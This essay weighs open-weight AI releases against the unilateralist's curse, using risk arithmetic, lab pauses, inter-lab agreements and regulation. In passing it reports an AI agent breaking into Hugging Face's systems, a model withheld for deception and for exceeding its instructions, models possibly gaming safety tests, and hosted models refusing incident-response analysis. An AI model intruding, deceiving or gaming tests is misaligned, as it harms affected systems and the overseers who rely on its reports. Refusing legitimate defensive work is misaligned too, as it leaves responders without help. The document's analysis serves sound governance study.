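In July 2026, Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs suspected of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

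Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft that opposes restrictions on open weights. They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Signing did not commit a company to opening its own best models, and Google and OpenAI still depend on selling access to closed ones.

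Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks the tests would have to be global to work. He also doubts that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years to put in place. By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

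Critics say closed models also let a few companies decide for everyone. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a closed model's developer alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, whereas people who have a model's weights can change how it behaves. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent essential technology from a handful of firms. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, gives the example of a dissident planning a protest, who with a hosted model has to trust a company that may hand over user data when a government asks. Running a model on the dissident's own computer avoids this, though Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need.

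Special access for researchers and auditors would not help this dissident, so the objection exposes a gap in Seger and colleagues' alternatives. It does not refute the argument about unilateral release, because a closed developer sets terms for its own customers, while published weights can also harm people who never use them. But it may change the balance of benefits and harms, since having many independent publishers is an advantage if companies err more often by withholding useful models than by releasing dangerous ones.

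Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, makes a case for waiting. It predicts that open models will probably become too dangerous to sustain, but that hacking or small attacks will come before a catastrophe and prompt governments to act. Closed models are about six months ahead, so they would also give some warning. The post acknowledges that AI might improve too quickly for a small bioterrorist attack to come first. Release is also irreversible, so a ban after the first attack could stop the next release, but the model that helped the attackers would stay in circulation.

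### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey offers a way to analyse the disagreement about attackers and defenders. The paper assumes that while a lab withholds a model, members of each group obtain a substitute at a constant rate, λ, by developing one, stealing one, distilling a hosted model or downloading a rival's. The chance that a given member has a substitute after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

Commey sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and at 0.70 for defenders. Publication gives everyone the model at once, so the groups that gain most are those in which most members lack a substitute. The table shows the position after one year if the model is equally useful to everyone.

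| Group | Assumed rate per year | Already have a substitute | Share of the full capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Casual misusers | Near 0 | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

These rates are assumed, and other values reverse the result. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release would add about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. The figure for casual misusers also assumes that they have no comparable open model. Once one exists, the next release adds much less to their capability.

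The rates depend on what other labs do, because their releases are one source of substitutes. Suppose, for illustration, that these releases account for 0.60 of each group's rate. If every lab withheld its weights, the rates would fall to 0.35 for adversaries and 0.10 for defenders, and after a year about 30% of adversaries and 10% of defenders would have a substitute. This would halve the adversaries' access, which no single lab could do, but it would cut the defenders' access even more. The answer to Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field therefore need not favour withholding.

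Commey also compares four release policies. Under the paper's main assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model about 1.7 years before everyone else. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, followed by hosted access and then release with minimal restrictions. Experts can remove the safeguards, but casual misusers are still deterred by them. A head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time.

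The ranking depends on the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Safeguarded open release ranked first in 43.6% of them and hosted access in 18.3%. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Hosted access's share fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and rose to 32.3% when Commey widened them.

Commey describes a case from July 2026 in which an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The company's response team asked commercial hosted models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model it ran on its own machines. The case does not show that publishing more weights would have prevented the attack, which OpenAI traced mainly to an internal research model running with reduced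 safeguards.

### Misjudged altruism or strategy?

One developer can decide for everyone even when the curse is not the reason. Commey describes a private lab as maximising π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the harm to society and χ is the share of the harm that the lab takes into account. Suppose a release would earn a lab 10 units and do 100 units of harm. A lab that counts only 5% of the harm will publish, since 10 − 5 is positive, even if it knows both figures exactly. A larger group of labs is more likely to include one that publishes because it has more to gain or cares less about the harm than the others, not because it is more optimistic.

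Recent releases look more like strategy than misjudged altruism. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on the company's commercial services and promised the weights by 4 November, giving those services a head start of up to twelve days. Nvidia is expanding its family of open models, hoping to sell more chips and software, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Governments have their own aims. China's 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for cross-border open-source communities, and Commey treats Kimi K3 as an example of that policy in practice. The American AI Action Plan of the same year also supports open weights.

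Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold weights. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that depend on advanced AI remaining scarce. Their decisions to keep models closed are therefore weak evidence that they think publication would be harmful.

Honest misjudgement may still play a part. Moonshot removed hacking material, which suggests that it gave some weight to harm, although it may also have wanted to avoid sanctions. Neither the industry letter nor Amodei's reply mentions the unilateralist's curse. The curse could help explain how much risk a company like Moonshot accepts, but commercial and national strategy better explain why it publishes weights. Amodei's proposed tests could settle some honest disagreements about danger, but not conflicts of interest.

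## Who should decide when one lab can act alone?

A lab that accepts the argument about the curse still has to decide how much weight to give everyone else's judgement. Bostrom and colleagues argue that well-meaning agents should become less willing to launch or block something on their own, which they call the principle of conformity. Agents can follow it by sharing information, adjusting their own estimates, or deferring to a group, a law or a vote.

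### Sharing, adjusting and deferring

Sharing information, where possible, gives the best results. Suppose five labs with independent errors, as in the earlier arithmetic, are considering a release worth −1. The average of their estimates has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. If they act on that average, the chance of a wrongful release is 1.3%, compared with 57.8% if each may act on its own estimate.

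The labs may not know who else has a similar model, and the information may be dangerous to share. They may also still disagree after sharing everything. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions and rationality, but people rarely start from the same beliefs. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes a further difficulty for AI labs. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others could check, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to game the tests of its behaviour. The test results that labs shared might therefore be little better than guesses.

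A lab that cannot talk to the others can instead lower its own estimate of the action's value, which amounts to setting the higher bar for acting that a fully rational agent would use.

A lab can defer to others without changing its beliefs, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They show that even a deliberately silly rule, under which only the tallest person able to act may decide, removes the group's bias, because the number of people who could act no longer matters. But that rule leaves everyone exposed to one person's mistakes. More practical rules are to follow existing laws and customs, or to hold a majority vote and accept the result. If no vote is possible, each agent can act only if it expects a majority would approve.

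Scientists have deferred to one another in this way without any law requiring it. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Connor Leahy showed similar deference when he decided to withhold a copy of GPT-2, but he was only one person, and his decision did not stop others from publishing.

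### Votes and vetoes

In a majority vote among the five labs, a harmful release goes ahead only if at least three of them make the same mistake. Each has a 15.9% chance of wrongly favouring it, so the chance that three, four or five do is

10 × 0.159³ × 0.841² + 5 × 0.159⁴ × 0.841 + 0.159⁵ ≈ 0.031

The vote gives the wrong result 3.1% of the time. Giving every lab a veto would prevent more harmful releases, but it would also block more beneficial ones. If the release is worth +1 and any of the five labs can block it, they wrongly block it 57.8% of the time.

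| Rule for five labs | Harmful release (−1) goes ahead | Good release (+1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab may act | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Two labs must approve | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| One chosen lab decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Any lab may block | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Requiring one other lab to agree removes more than two thirds of the risk of a harmful release and blocks very few good ones. The labs could reasonably require four approvals where a wrongful release would do much more damage than a wrongful delay, as with dangerous weights that nobody can recall. A harmful release would then go ahead 0.3% of the time, and a good one would be blocked 18.1% of the time.

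Voting helps less when labs make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, a majority errs about 12% of the time. That is much lower than the 38% when any lab may act, but only a little lower than the 15.9% for a single lab.

The result also depends on who votes. The labs able to publish a model are a biased sample of opinion, because a company that thought the model too dangerous may never have built it. Suppose eight companies considered building one and three refused because of the danger. The five that built it might approve its release by three votes to two, while a vote of all eight would have rejected it by five to three. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem. They also point out that if two of three capable agents favour an initiative but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it, it seems wrong to settle the matter by a vote among the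 three. But they see an argument for a smaller electorate too, since it seems unfair to count the vote of someone who intends to ignore the result.

The case for giving more people a say in open-weight releases is strong, because a model can harm people who never use it. Seger and colleagues also want to move some of the decision-making away from private labs. But a public vote on each model would be slow, and most voters would depend on evidence that the labs control. Elected governments and expert regulators are a more plausible way to represent the public.

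### When the dissenter is right

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam that showed how badly the war was going. Most people with the clearance to read them presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those colleagues, the principle of conformity would apparently have required him to stay silent.

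Bostrom and colleagues accept that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that following the principle of conformity throughout history might not have made things better. They reply that people may remember the successful dissenters and forget the others. They add that Ellsberg's imaginary vote could have included the public, who might well have wanted to know. And if fear and deference already held people back too much, they argue, the curse may have brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level.

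A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, turns this last concession into an objection. It argues that loyalty, conformity, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things still discourage people from acting alone, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. The post recommends debating the specific harm an action might do instead. It accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but argues that those harms are widely understood and that altruists acting alone play only a minor part.

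The model of the curse supports part of this. Suppose social pressure already stops each of five people from acting unless they estimate an initiative's value at above 1. They miss an initiative worth +1 only 3.1% of the time. If somebody persuades them to raise the bar to 2, to correct for a bias they no longer have, they miss it 42.2% of the time.

The post's historical examples are less persuasive. They include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. The principle applies among well-meaning colleagues who disagree about the common good, so it would not have required Tubman to defer to slaveholders or Schindler to defer to Nazi officials. One reader makes the same point about Ellsberg, since many of the people who kept the papers secret were involved in what the papers revealed. Another suggests that people should "think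 unilaterally, act multilaterally", which preserves the independent thinking that good group decisions need.

AI companies also face different pressures than whistleblowers do. A lab that releases a strong model gains customers and prestige, so there is less reason to think it already hesitates too much. The objection applies more strongly to an employee who wants to reveal a danger the company is hiding.

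Armstrong also objects that people may not need a special principle if institutions already catch optimists' errors often. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet with sulphates, but it is unlikely to try, because countries are used to settling such matters through long negotiations in which they share information and overrule a few objectors. Armstrong makes exceptions for rare disasters, weak regulation and new technology. Leaded petrol, for example, spread in the 1920s because governments could not regulate pollution effectively. Armstrong thinks large technology companies need particular care because they can give a product to so many people at once that it may be too popular for governments to restrict later. This concern applies to a leading AI lab, even one that offers only hosted access.

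### What one lab's restraint achieves

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson agrees with the decision but thinks a private company should not have made it. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and companies further behind had a strong incentive to release their own models. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

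Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this a substantial delay in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse (Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

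The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low, but that the effect is small because other research continues. Amodei wrote in a footnote to the announcement that he expected Anthropic's smaller-scale research to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's separate promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If that practice continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

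A single lab can settle the matter for everybody by releasing a model, but rarely by holding back. If one of five labs gives up publishing, the chance that somebody wrongly publishes a model worth −1 falls only from 57.8% to 49.9%. The difference is greatest for open weights, because a lab can't withdraw them as it can a hosted model, though withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo any damage it has already done.

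Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that restraint can spread. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually took more interest in the practice. If so, a cautious lab removes itself from the labs that might act and also makes the others less ready to act. Amodei admits that this influence is strongest for a lab in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards inadequate and does not think the influence justifies the acceleration.

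One reader of StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic for not stopping altogether, arguing that a lab should not stop alone if it thinks things have an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and 60% in a rival's. This reasoning is sound if the estimates are right, but several labs can each believe they are the safest, and at most one can be right. A lab that continues for this reason should lower its estimate of its own safety, just as a lab that wants to publish should lower its estimate of the benefits.

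### Agreements between labs

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that labs preserve human control by agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It argues that cautious labs fall behind without shared rules, and reports that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

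Under this proposal, labs would mainly defer to a group rule, with some sharing of information through the common measure. The proposal is not yet binding. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Those details matter because the agreement would have to restrain the lab most confident in its own model, which is also the one most likely to think a limit is mistaken.

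OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to a joint decision over cryptography. In a statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

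Here the labs shared information with the government and gave it a say. That approach suits a case where publishing the details to consult more people could itself cause the harm. But two labs made such discoveries separately, which suggests that a third could too, and their statement would not bind it. The companies acknowledge that American labs are not the only ones. They are moving their own systems to newer forms of encryption by mid-2027 and urging others to do the same, so their plan does not depend on everyone staying silent.

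### Laws and borders

A law can bind a lab that would ignore an agreement. Amodei wants the American government to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects officials to face contested judgement calls because so little is known about measuring these risks, but would still rather rely on them than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

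In the model of the curse, such a regulator can reduce the risk of a harmful release even if it judges no better than a lab. Suppose any of five labs may propose a release, but one regulator, whose errors are independent of theirs, must approve it. The chance that a harmful release goes ahead falls from 57.8% to 9.2%, but the regulator also wrongly stops a good release 15.9% of the time. It would add much less protection if it relied on the labs' own tests, because it would share their errors.

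Bills before Congress would give the government a power of this kind, but none has become law. The EU already has binding rules in its AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. In both cases, labs would defer to a public institution even when they disagreed with it. Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. That guards against a federal rule that is too weak, but if a company cannot offer a different model in each state, the strictest state decides for the whole country, much as a single veto would.

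China's draft export controls would bind Chinese developers if the government adopted them, though they serve national interests as well as safety. They exempt technology that is already public, which is realistic but limits them to what developers have not yet published.

National rules can also recreate the problem between countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every lab obeys its own government, the country that judges an initiative most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Weights published there are then available in all the other countries. If the regulators in five countries each err 15.9% of the time, at least one will permit a harmful release 57.8% of the time, the same as with five labs. If each country instead decided by a majority of five independent experts, its error rate would fall to 3.1%, but the chance that at least one country allowed the release would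 still be 14.6% with five countries and 46.8% with twenty.

Only an agreement among the countries able to act would close this gap, and those countries have competing interests as well as different views of the common good. Amodei thinks that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires a deal with China. The AI Futures Project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a deal, and resuming slowly if the talks fail. Such a deal would itself face the veto problem, because any capable country could block a treaty that needs all of their signatures.
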